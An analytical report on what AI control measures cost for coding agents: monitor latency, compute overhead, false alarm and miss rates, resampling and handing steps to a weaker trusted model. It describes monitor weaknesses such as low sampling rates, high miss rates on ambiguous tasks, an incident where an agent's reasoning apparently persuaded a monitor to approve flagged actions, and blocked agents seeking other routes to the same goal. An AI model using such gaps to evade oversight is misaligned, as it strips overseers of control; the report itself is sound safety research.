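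Waiting matters most when somebody is watching the agent work. An engineer who asks for a small fix may notice a pause before every command, even if the pauses total only half a minute. An engineer who finds them annoying may switch the checks off.

Occasional long waits can be a problem even when the average wait is short. If the server's check times out, Anthropic has Claude Code refuse the action, so a slow check can stop harmless work. Codex also reports timeouts to the agent, but with a message that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action was unsafe.

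An overnight run can tolerate much more delay. According to Anthropic, the self-driving technology company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work through the night and have code ready for review by morning. Suppose that such a run takes 1,000 actions, that 7.2% of them need a check, as in OpenAI's illustration, and that each check takes five seconds. The run would finish six minutes later. Checking every action would add 83 minutes, which might not matter if the work was still ready by morning.

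## How much computing do the checks use?

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind seems to have published a comparable figure. OpenAI's estimate mainly covers training and evaluation, and its monitor raises alarms without holding actions back. Checking a coding agent's actions before they run could use much more computing or somewhat less, depending mostly on how much text the monitor reads and how often.

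### What the 20% covers

When OpenAI gave the estimate, it required the new monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations of models that could use tools and were at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it extended the requirement to any use, including everyday work, of Astra with tools. Astra was an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. The new rule therefore covered engineers who used Astra as a coding agent but not those who used Sol, although OpenAI's older monitor already read the company's internal coding sessions.

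The 20% is a share of the inference that OpenAI monitors, not of all its computing. A training run, for example, also uses computing to update the model. If inference made up half of a run's computing (an assumed share), monitoring would add only 10% to the run's total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't work out how much computing the monitoring uses overall.

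The monitoring probably uses more computing now than it did at the time of the August estimate. By late October, it had expanded to cover all internal Codex traffic, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. The August estimate was also rough, because OpenAI said the amount of computing varied substantially between training and evaluation workloads but gave no range.

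The 20% estimate also leaves out the computing an agent would use to retry a refused step or find another way, because the monitor doesn't refuse individual actions.

### How a cheap screen keeps the bill down

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the monitoring into four layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Each layer generally uses more computing than the one before but handles fewer cases.

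Activation probes use little computing because they reuse activations, the numbers that the agent's model has already computed to choose its next token. A probe is a small classifier that checks these numbers for worrying patterns. It adds a little arithmetic, whereas a second language model would have to process all the text again. OpenAI can therefore run probes on every token that a monitored model produces.

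The reviewer is a language model that reads the coding agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, the investigative agent reconstructs what happened and may read the coding agent's whole history or write and run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, the last layer compares the record with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person.

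According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that produces false alarms. It also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Suppose the probes flag 100 sessions out of 1,000. The reviewer then reads those 100 plus 45 of the other 900, or 145 sessions instead of 1,000, and uses about 85% less computing.

The random sample limits how much computing the probes can save, because the reviewer would still read one in twenty of the sessions they passed, however accurate they became. Diario TI reports that OpenAI accepts the extra computing because it is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

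False alarms use computing too. Assuming an investigation uses twenty times as much computing as a review, and the reviewer sends one session in every hundred for investigation, investigations add 20% to the computing used for reviews. If the reviewer became twice as likely to send sessions for investigation, investigations would add 40%.

According to NDTV Profit, internal Codex traffic skips the low-compute probes, because of their sensitivity, and goes straight to the reviewer. A language model therefore has to read all of it. OpenAI limits the computing this takes by running the reviewer mainly at the end of a turn rather than at every action.

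Other labs have also used probes as the first check. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent research, describes papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes screen the traffic and a language model examines what they flag. Both systems are meant to detect people misusing a model, for example to plan cyberattacks. They are good evidence that the method is practical at scale, but not that a probe would detect an agent deleting the wrong branches.

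A lab can reduce computing further by monitoring only a sample of its traffic. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed some of its traffic at a rate of 0.2%. That reduces the amount of text the monitor reads by 99.8%, but the monitor will probably miss any given incident. The traffic sampled at this rate included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models broke into real systems.

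Anthropic also uses monitors that are weaker than the models they watch. A weaker model is usually cheaper to run, but it may miss more. In OpenAI's tests, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on Terra and Luna, two presumably cheaper models in the same family. Diario TI notes that OpenAI had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol, which explains part of the difference.

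### What 20% would cost for one researcher

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The figures cover everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. Many researchers run several agents at once, and in total the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

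If monitoring added 20% to costs, it would add $120 a day for the median researcher and $1,400 a day for one at the 90th percentile. Assuming 250 working days a year, that comes to $30,000 and $350,000 a year.

These amounts can change quickly. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about OpenAI's figures, puts the median in late March at $14 a day, 20% of which is $2.80. The percentage could have stayed the same all summer while the cost per researcher rose more than fortyfold.

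But OpenAI values this use at the API prices it charges outside developers, and its own costs are probably lower. Those prices help pay for things like developing the model, while the cost of one more internal request is mainly chips and electricity. The conversion to dollars also assumes that the monitor and the agent cost the same per unit of computing. List prices differ between models, so 20% more computing may not raise the bill by 20%.

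For a lab that is short of chips, the research it gives up to run the checks may matter more than the money it spends on them. When new security rules restricted work on Astra in August, OpenAI found that training runs on other models took up about 85% of the computing this freed. Researchers would probably also use the computing that now goes to the monitor.

It's also hard to say whether the 20% is too high or too low for coding agents. Internal Codex traffic skips the probes, which increases the computing needed to monitor it, but the reviewer runs only once or a few times per turn, which reduces it. Nobody has published the size of either effect. To stop actions before they ran, the lab would need many more checks than one per turn.

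### Why checking every action costs more

Suppose a coding agent takes 200 actions on a task, and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record, including command output (both numbers are assumed). A monitor that reads the finished record once reads 200,000 tokens.

A monitor that checks each action beforehand needs to know what came earlier. It can't tell whether deleting a branch is acceptable without knowing what the user asked for and what the agent has found out since. If it gets the full history every time, it reads about 1,000 tokens for the first check, 2,000 for the next, and 200,000 for the last. The total is:

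**1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 20.1 million tokens**

The repeated readings use about a hundred times as many tokens as reading the record once, and the gap widens as tasks get longer. With 400 actions, the single reading would double to 400,000 tokens, but the repeated readings would roughly quadruple, to 80.2 million.

Nearly all of this is text that the monitor has already read. Providers typically charge less for repeated text, because they can reuse stored results. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price (an assumed discount), the monitor pays full price for 0.2 million new tokens and a tenth for the other 19.9 million:

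**0.2 million + 0.1 × 19.9 million = 2.19 million tokens at full price**

Even with a large discount on repeated text, checking every action costs about eleven times as much as one reading at the end. That ratio depends heavily on the discount. If repeated text cost a quarter of the normal price, the bill would equal the full price of 5.2 million tokens. Stored results also expire, so after a long gap between checks the lab might have to pay full price for the monitor to read the whole history again.

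For any number of evenly spaced checks, the cost compared with a single reading is:

**1 + price of repeated text × (number of checks − 1) ÷ 2**

The price is a fraction of the full price, here 0.1. The formula gives 10.95 with 200 checks and 1.95 with 20, so checking one action in ten instead of every action would cut the monitor's reading bill by about 82%. A lab that exempts harmless actions, as auto mode and Auto-review do, therefore saves computing as well as time.

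The agent also rereads its own history at every step, so under the same assumptions it too reads about 2.2 million tokens. A monitor that used the same model to check every action would roughly double the cost of reading, while one that read the record at the end would add about 9%. A lab could check every action and add only about 20% by using a monitor whose price per token was a fifth of the agent's. These percentages leave out the cost of writing the agent's answers, and including it would make them all smaller.

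AgentBouncer's checks raised the cost of using the models by 38%. The increase was well below 100% because AgentBouncer's model judged only a few requests per task.

The monitor uses much less computing to write its verdicts than to read the material it checks. Suppose it explains each verdict in 200 tokens, and writing a token takes five times as much computing as reading one (both figures are assumed). Over 200 checks, the explanations would take as much computing as reading another 0.2 million tokens, which is less than a tenth of what the monitor already uses for reading. Auto mode's fast first stage avoids most of this by giving a one-word verdict, but it still has to read the material.

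This arithmetic stops applying to very long sessions once the agent starts summarising its earlier work. Each summary shortens the history, and so shortens the text that a monitor has to read at each check. Checking a session of several thousand actions would still take a lot of computing, but once the summaries begin, the total would rise roughly in proportion to the session's length.

### Showing the monitor less text

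Showing the monitor only the last few actions saves less computing than one might expect. If the monitor always sees the last ten actions, the beginning of its prompt changes at every check, so it can't reuse stored results and almost everything it reads counts in full. In the example above, the total is 1.96 million tokens, only about a tenth less than with the full history and the discount for reused results. The monitor would also no longer see the user's original request unless the lab added it back each time.

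A better method is to keep the whole sequence but leave out the bulky parts. Most of the text in a coding session can be file contents, test results and other output, while the commands are short. If we assume that the user's messages and the agent's commands make up a tenth of the text, a monitor that reads only those reads 0.22 million tokens over 200 checks, about the same as reading the full record once.

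| What the monitor reads in the 200-action example | Tokens read | Equivalent at full price |
|---|---|---|
| Full record, once at the end | 0.2 million | 0.2 million |
| Full history, after every 20 actions | 1.1 million | 0.29 million |
| Full history, before one action in ten | 2.1 million | 0.39 million |
| Last ten actions, before every action | 1.96 million | 1.96 million |
| A tenth of the history, before every action | 2.01 million | 0.22 million |
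| Full history, before every action | 20.1 million | 2.19 million |

All the figures in the table assume that repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price.

Showing the monitor less saves computing but can make its judgement worse. A command that deletes five branches looks the same whether or not somebody is still working on them, and the evidence may be in an output that the monitor doesn't see. Auto-review's reviewer can look up what its shortened record leaves out, so OpenAI uses computing for extra reading only when the reviewer needs it.

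Anthropic adds small pieces of relevant information instead. It shows auto mode's monitor the current state of the repository, where the project's code and its past versions are stored, before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also has the monitor check whether code is going to a public or a private destination. These additions were among the main changes Anthropic made after Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks. All the changes together reduced the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Processing a few lines about the repository takes far less computing than processing the full history, and for a deletion those lines may be more useful.

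More text can even make a monitor worse. In an incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning, compared with about 50% when it couldn't, according to Diario TI's account of METR's analysis. The agent's justification seems to have persuaded the monitor that the actions were acceptable. But this was only one incident, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use a model's reasoning to find problems that its actions alone might not reveal. A lab would have to test which parts of the record help its monitor before cutting any to save money.

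### Who pays for the checks

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the computing that auto mode's monitor uses. Anthropic says the monitor adds a small number of tokens to each tool call, but doesn't give a figure. The change came a week before auto mode started becoming the default on most of these plans, so customers didn't have to pay for a check they hadn't chosen.

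Enterprise customers and developers who use Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider weren't included at first. Anthropic said it planned to stop charging them too, around when it made auto mode their default, and expected to do both within about a month.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the 20% for internal monitoring reflects internal research and that the company won't pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web. It's still unclear who pays when a customer uses Auto-review, which is a separate system.

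Anthropic still pays to run a check when it stops charging customers for it. Customers have one less reason to turn auto mode off, and Anthropic now saves money whenever it makes the monitor cheaper or exempts another harmless action. Anthropic was already paying for both the agent and the monitor when its own engineers used Claude Code.

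## What does it cost to stop an action and have the same model try again?

A false alarm usually makes a coding agent take a few extra steps. Anthropic has published a false alarm rate of 0.4% for auto mode. At that rate, the extra steps add at most a percent or two to the agent's work. The overhead rises steeply if the monitor flags more actions, or if the agent has no other acceptable way to do the task, in which case it may take a long detour or have to wait for a person.

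### Two ways to try again

Auto mode and Auto-review refuse an action and tell the agent why, while resampling discards it without comment and generates the step afresh.

After a refusal, Anthropic tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. OpenAI tells Codex not to pursue the same outcome by other means and lets it continue only with "a materially safer alternative".

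An agent can sometimes still finish its task if it is told why its action was blocked. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that runs each command in a sandbox, shows the monitor what changed, and then keeps the result or undoes it. In one test, a user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a particular program. The program also overwrote a source file, so Caper undid the command and told the agent why. The agent then read the deployment script, copied the files itself and finished the job with the source intact.

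The agent needed three more commands after that refusal. In another example, a database update would also have deleted three tables, and the agent needed five more commands to do the update safely. Resampling would probably have done worse in both cases, because the user had named the command to run and a fresh attempt from the same prompt would likely have produced it again.

Ending the task at the first alarm prevents more harmless work than either kind of retry. In *ToolSafe*'s tests, systems that did this completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks. When the agent got the monitor's feedback and carried on, it completed about as many as before, and sometimes more. *ToolSafe* attributes part of this to a more accurate monitor rather than to the feedback.

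### How often the monitors are wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The fast first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls. The second stage reviewed those flagged calls and left 0.4% of all harmless calls blocked.

The second stage also increased the number of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic had collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% of them and the full system missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the monitor's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

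Anthropic's later tests of auto mode measured misses but not false alarms. In a study Anthropic published in August, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%. Anthropic strengthened the monitor after Apollo Research's attacks. The monitor then caught about half of the new attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic didn't publish a new false alarm rate for the strengthened version. If the monitor became stricter as well as better informed, it may now stop more harmless actions than it did in March.

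The rates also depend heavily on the work. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left unclear which systems the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. Among the 160 actions that reached the monitor, it stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones and missed 70.3% of the harmful ones. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's results to the workload and don't dispute Anthropic's figures. But an engineer who gives vague instructions should expect a false-alarm rate far above 0.4%.

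Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox, all of which OpenAI's staff had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% are not all false alarms, because people sometimes approve dangerous actions.

| Test | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, fast stage only, on real work (March 2026) | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Auto mode, both stages, on real work (March 2026) | 0.4% | 17% |
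| Auto mode, both stages, on 1,000 artificial data leaks (March 2026) | Not measured | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, on 160 checked actions in ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| Auto mode, on 1,053 planted commands (August 2026) | Not measured | 11% |
| Auto-review, on requests that users had approved (March 2026) | At most about 0.9% | Not measured |
| Auto-review, on artificial overeager actions (April 2026) | Not measured | 9.7% |
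| Auto-review, on MonitoringBench's hard cases (April 2026) | Not measured | 3.9% |

The table doesn't show which system is better, since the tests used different actions. In the MonitoringBench test, Auto-review also had an easier task, because refusing any one action in a long record counted as a success.

### How small rates add up

A rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a long session gives the monitor many chances to make a mistake. If false alarms are independent of one another, the chance of at least one in a session is:

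**1 − (1 − false alarm rate)^number of checked actions**

| Checked actions in a session | Chance of a false alarm at 0.4% | Chance of a false alarm at 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 59% |
| 50 | 18% | 99% |
| 200 | 55% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 98% | Almost 100% |

These are actions that the monitor checks, and a session normally contains many others that it doesn't. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 tool calls included some that the monitor wouldn't have checked. If they did, the rate among checked actions would be higher than 0.4%.

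Wu and colleagues also found that blocks accumulate over a task. They ran auto mode on SABER, a set of coding tasks in which the obvious approach causes harm, with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's monitor. It blocked 10.1% of the commands. The average task needed only about six commands, but 48.6% of the tasks had at least one block. Many of those blocks were correct, so these figures don't measure false alarms in ordinary work.

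In practice, false alarms probably aren't independent. *StepGuard* found that 43.6% of its monitor's false alarms came from harmless uses of sensitive tools, and 25.7% from suspicious material that the agent had handled safely. An agent managing passwords or cloud accounts uses sensitive tools constantly and could set off false alarms repeatedly, while one correcting a web page's layout may never use those tools and could set off none. Fewer sessions would then have a false alarm than the table suggests, but those sessions would have more of them.

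The payroll software company Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 contained a refusal by auto mode. This figure doesn't by itself show that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, though *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents it as evidence of that. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce a refusal in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked actions. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the refusals made sense and came with an explanation, which is encouraging but only one person's experience.

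Whether a stop is likely to be right depends mainly on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose one checked action in 10,000 is harmful. In 10,000 checks, auto mode would wrongly stop about 40 harmless actions and have an 83% chance of stopping the harmful one, so about 49 of every 50 stops would be false. If one action in 100 were harmful, only about a third of the same monitor's stops would be false.

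The same assumption helps explain why Anthropic accepts a second stage that misses more harmful actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the second stage lets through one additional harmful action in about 96,000 checks, but prevents about 7,800 false stops. If each false stop took one minute of the agent's time (also an assumption), catching that one action would take 130 hours. That would be worthwhile if the action deleted a company's main database, but not if it deleted a few branches that somebody could restore.

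### When the agent has to give up

After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Anthropic's auto mode normally brings in a person. If the agent is running without a user interface, the harness ends the process instead, so an overnight job could stop hours before anyone notices.

Codex has a similar limit, but counts refusals within a single turn. OpenAI interrupts the turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. Any other outcome, such as an approval, resets the consecutive count.

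Independent false alarms would hardly ever trigger these limits. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance that the monitor wrongly refuses three particular harmless actions in a row is about one in 16 million, and 20 false alarms would take an average of 5,000 checked actions. An agent that reaches the limit is much more likely to be trying variations on one action that the monitor consistently refuses. The action may be dangerous, or the monitor may keep misunderstanding it. More attempts would probably waste computing in both cases, so the limit also caps the computing used on retries.

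If a lab used auto mode for work like Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, people would often have to step in because of false alarms alone. With a false alarm rate of 31.9%, three false alarms in a row would occur after about 44 harmless actions on average, and a total of 20 after about 63.

A user who thinks Codex was wrong to refuse an action can approve a single retry of that exact action. Auto-review still checks the retry, and can refuse it again if the lab's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Correcting a false alarm this way takes a person's time and a second review.

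### What a refusal adds to the work

Anthropic says a false alarm leads to "a single retry", after which the agent usually finds another way. OpenAI's figures are a little less favourable. In the illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review reviews 720 of 10,000 actions and refuses seven. The agent continues by a safer route after four of these refusals, and stops to ask the user after the other three. Across OpenAI's internal use, Codex recovers by itself from more than half of refusals.

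The three cases where the agent stops and asks the user probably account for most of the delay. Suppose each recovery takes four extra steps of four seconds each, and each user takes ten minutes to answer. The four recoveries then add about a minute, while the three questions add half an hour. The recoveries also add little computing, since 16 extra steps in 10,000 is 0.16%. A lab would reduce the delay from refusals more by helping the agent recover from one more of them than by making every recovery twice as fast.

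A refusal costs much more when it rules out the normal way of doing a task. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of a model and a harness on 89 programming tasks, first with free access to the computer and then under strict security rules. The rules limited the agents to approved websites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. The agents weren't told about the rules, and forbidden actions failed with an ordinary error message.

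About a third of the runs under the strict rules were blocked at least once. When an agent succeeded at the same task with and without the rules, the restricted run took 13% more time, 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens. On 32 tasks, the rules stopped the standard solution from working, but another solution was still possible. Successful runs on those tasks took 36% more time and 70% more tokens, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, the rules made little difference.

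The agents rarely gave up early. Most of the additional failures were runs that reached the time limit or ended with a wrong solution. Davidovich and colleagues ran each of two tasks 100 times with and without the strict rules. The median cost of a run roughly tripled on both, almost entirely because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling a set of tools from source when it couldn't install them. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

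This is a harsher test than a false alarm in auto mode or Auto-review. The rules blocked the same actions however the agent justified them, and nobody was available to lift the rules. The agents also weren't told why they were blocked. Runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 of them, and an agent that kept retrying a blocked website might have stopped sooner if it had known the block was deliberate. But Davidovich and colleagues didn't test the same blocks with explanations, so it's unclear how much explanations would have helped.

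Refusals can also leave work unfinished. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Code safely completed 44.0% of the SABER tasks with auto mode and 54.1% with YoloFS, a system that shows the agent what each command changed but never blocks anything. Auto mode caused harm less often, in 14.8% of tasks compared with 21.2%. Some of the gap in safe completion may be due to the summaries that YoloFS gives the agent, and ordinary coding tasks would trigger far fewer blocks. Still, on risky work, blocking may keep the agent from completing a substantial share of tasks, as well as causing a few retries.

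### What resampling would cost

The computing needed for resampling depends on how many steps the monitor flags and how many new attempts the model makes at each. Let f be the share of steps flagged and k the number of new attempts per flagged step. If an attempt costs as much as an ordinary step, then:

**extra generation = f × k**

Making three new attempts at each flagged step adds 1.2% more computing if the monitor flags 0.4% of steps, and 25.5% if it flags 8.5%. The 0.4% and 8.5% are the false alarm rates of auto mode's full system and its fast stage, and using them here assumes that harmful actions are rare enough to ignore. Resampling after the slow stage would therefore add little computing, while resampling everything the fast stage flags would add about as much as OpenAI's whole monitoring system, which adds roughly 20%.

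The two rates come to about $7 and $153 a day for the median researcher at OpenAI, who used more than $600 of inference a day in August, and to $84 and $1,785 for a researcher at the 90th percentile. These figures assume that the monitor checks every step, and the cost falls in proportion if it checks only some. At Auto-review's rate of seven refusals in 10,000 actions, three attempts per refusal would add only 0.21%, or about $1.26 a day for the median researcher.

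Each new attempt also needs a check. If a check costs a fraction c of what a step costs, the formula becomes:

**extra cost of resampling = f × k × (1 + c)**

If the monitor costs a fifth as much as the agent (an assumed ratio), the 1.2% rises to 1.4% and the 25.5% to 30.6%. If it costs as much as the agent, the original figures double to 2.4% and 51%. These totals exclude the cost of checking every original step, which is usually larger when the monitor flags few steps.

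The lab can generate three new attempts in parallel, or up to three one at a time until the monitor passes one. Parallel attempts keep the agent waiting for only one round, but the lab pays for all three even if the first would have been enough. If the lab generates them one at a time, it pays for an average of 1 + q + q² attempts, where q is the chance that the monitor also flags a new attempt.

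The table assumes that it takes four seconds to generate a step and 1.5 seconds to check it.

| Method | Average attempts per flagged step | Extra generation at f = 0.4% | Extra generation at f = 8.5% | Average wait per flagged step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, q = 10% | 1.11 | 0.4% | 9.4% | 6.1 seconds |
| In turn, q = 50% | 1.75 | 0.7% | 14.9% | 9.6 seconds |
| In turn, q = 90% | 2.71 | 1.1% | 23.0% | 14.9 seconds |
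| Three in parallel | 3 | 1.2% | 25.5% | 5.5 seconds |

At the lower rate, the choice hardly affects waiting time, since even a 15-second wait at one step in 250 averages 0.06 seconds per step. At the higher rate, waiting would add almost 14 minutes to a session of 1,000 steps with attempts in turn and a q of 50%, compared with about eight minutes in parallel. An overnight job could use attempts in turn, which are cheaper, while an engineer watching the screen might prefer the faster parallel attempts.

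Parallel attempts may also cost less than the formula suggests. Late in a session, reading the history can account for most of a step's cost, even at the discount for stored results. For example, reading a history of 100,000 tokens at a tenth of the normal price costs as much as reading 10,000 new tokens. Writing a step of 200 tokens at five times the normal reading price adds the equivalent of another 1,000, for a total of 11,000 per attempt. A lab that runs its own model could process the history once and write all three attempts from it, for about 13,000 instead of 33,000.

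To encourage variety, the lab could add a note asking the model for a different approach, but the note should go at the end of the prompt so that the stored results stay usable. According to PurePC's *OpenAI ujawnia architekturę agenta Codex CLI*, a Polish news report on how Codex works, even changing the order of the agent's tools partway through a conversation can lose those results.

Discarding a harmless step may also make the work worse. If the task needs a sensitive tool, the monitor may reject the best attempt each time and eventually pass one that avoids the tool and does the job badly. A refusal with a reason lets the agent ask for permission and avoid proposing the same action again, but after resampling, the agent may run into the same problem ten steps later, and the lab then has to pay for more attempts.

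Neither kind of retry fully solves the problem. The second attempt may have the same fault as the first, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a single, unreplicated study in which blocked agents looked for other ways to reach the same goal.

### Avoiding the retry

A lab can save more by preventing false alarms than by making retries cheaper, and giving the monitor better evidence may cost very little. Wu and colleagues tested a monitor on pairs of tasks in which the request and the command were identical, but one version of the program did damage and the other was harmless. Given only the conversation and the command, the monitor blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. Given a short report of what the command had done as well, it blocked only 1.0% of them and prevented more of the damage.

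On the SABER tasks, the reports raised the average cost of a task from 1.7 cents to 1.9 cents and left the median time for a decision almost unchanged, at about three seconds. Running commands in a sandbox that can undo them added half a second for each command the monitor allowed and 1.5 seconds for each one it blocked. The monitor cost about two and a half times as much as the agent, mainly because the agent used a very cheap model.

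This method works only where the sandbox can undo a command's effects, as do other methods that run a command before its check is finished. Wu and colleagues therefore cut the sandbox off from the network. If a command tried to delete branches on a shared server, the report would show only that it had tried to connect. The monitor would still have to judge from the conversation whether the user wanted those branches deleted.

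## What does it cost to let a weaker model take over or rewrite the action?

No AI lab has published what it costs to edit its own coding agents' actions or to hand control to a weaker, trusted model. An estimate has to start from the cost of each part of these responses and from similar practices, such as products that send flagged requests to a less capable model. Late in a session, one takeover can cost more than ten times as much as an ordinary step, because the weaker model has to read everything that has happened so far. The quality of the work drops only a little if the weaker model writes a few steps, but much more if it does the rest of the task. An editor has to read about as much as a model that takes over, and the value of editing depends heavily on how often the editor breaks a harmless command.

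### Reading the history again

When one of Anthropic's safeguards against misuse stops a customer's request, the company's software can retry it on another Claude model. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that one model can't use another's stored results, so the second model has to process the whole conversation from scratch. Anthropic warns that this makes the next turn in Claude Code slower and more expensive.

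List prices give a rough idea of this cost. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's strongest public model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, but only $0.20 per million for text it has already processed. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5.5, a somewhat weaker model, at $4 and $20. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the small Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and five times as much for longer ones.

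The table assumes the next step is 200 tokens long. It leaves out the cost of reading the newest command output, which is billed at full price whichever model reads it.

| Model that writes the next step | Cost after 80,000 tokens of history | Cost after 120,000 tokens of history |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, continuing its own work | 2.4 cents | 3.2 cents |
| Opus 5.5, taking over | 32.4 cents | 48.4 cents |
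| Haiku 5.5, taking over | 0.8 cents | 6.1 cents |

Opus 5.5 is half the price of Fable 5.2 per token, but at 80,000 tokens, having Opus take over a step costs over 13 times as much as having Fable generate another. Resampling three new attempts from Fable would cost about 7 cents. Takeovers by Opus would add about 5% to the cost of generating steps at this length if the monitor flagged 0.4% of steps, and would more than double that cost if it flagged 8.5%.

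These are customer prices, and a lab's own costs may follow them only loosely. Anthropic refunds customers the extra cost of processing the conversation a second time, but the processing still takes computing power, which the lab would have to supply for an internal agent.

A lab also needs enough spare capacity to run the trusted model whenever the monitor calls for it. In Anthropic's system, if the substitute model is overloaded, the customer gets the refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to plan the substitute's capacity around the number of refusals they expect. A lab that already sells the trusted model to customers probably has some capacity it can use for this.

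Even with the whole history, the substitute may lack some of the information the first model had. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, none of the models it allows as substitutes can read the refusing model's reasoning. The substitute gets the commands and their results, but not the plan behind them. Anthropic warns developers that dropping earlier reasoning can significantly increase the number of tokens a model writes, presumably because the model has to redo that reasoning.

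Anthropic restricts access to the reasoning partly to stop rivals from copying its models, so a lab could let its own trusted model read the reasoning. But the reasoning might persuade the trusted model to repeat the suspicious action, as it seems to have persuaded the monitor in the Mythos 5 incident.

### How much worse the work gets

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and the agent's own model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, while the trusted model manages 99%. Both rates are assumed. If a single wrong step ruins the task, and mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of success when the trusted model writes r of the steps is:

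**0.999^(100 − r) × 0.99^r**

| Steps written by the trusted model | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 90.5% |
| 1 | 89.7% |
| 10 | 82.7% |
| 50 | 57.5% |
| All 100 | 36.6% |

The trusted model makes ten times as many mistakes, but letting it write one step lowers the chance of success by less than a percentage point. If a monitor checked every step, the average chance of success would be 90.2% if it flagged 0.4% of steps and 83.8% if it flagged 8.5%.

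Real agents often notice a failed test and repair the damage, so a bad step does less harm than the formula suggests. But a monitor flags deletions, permission changes and uploads, and a weaker model may be much worse at those than at its average step. Mistakes can also cluster, since a model that has misunderstood the request may get every step wrong.

The gap between a lab's best models can be much smaller than in this example. On FrontierSWE v2, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and Opus 5.5 scored 62.3%. On another, FrontierCode 2.0, they scored 49.1% and 45.5%. If every FrontierSWE task took 100 equally hard steps, the models' success rates per step would be 99.64% and 99.53%. Letting Opus write ten of the steps would then lower Fable's score only from 69.9% to 69.1%.

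An earlier pair of models had even closer scores. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 70% on CursorBench 3.2, another coding test, at $8.23 per task, while Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32 per task.

But a lab may not trust its second-best model. It might have more confidence in an older one that it has used for longer, although coding models become outdated quickly. Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 replaced, scored only 56.3% on FrontierSWE v2 and 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0. A small model might also be easier to trust, and Haiku 5.5 would be the cheapest substitute. However, Anthropic recommends Haiku for simple coding and Opus 5.5 for complex work, so Haiku may also be the most likely to get a difficult step wrong.

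### Handing the task back

Returning to the stronger model after the trusted model's step uses little computing. If its stored results haven't expired, the stronger model only has to read what is new. In Anthropic's system, it can also read both models' reasoning again when it returns.

The stronger model may then propose the same action again. Similarly, Anthropic warns users in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that if they switch back to the stronger model while the original request is still in the conversation, the safeguards may trigger again. In the branch example, the trusted model might list the branches with their dates, and the agent might then issue the same deletion. A second takeover soon afterwards would be cheaper if the lab had stored the trusted model's processing, but the agent would be no closer to finishing. A short note explaining why the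 trusted model stepped in might help, as an explanation does after a refusal.

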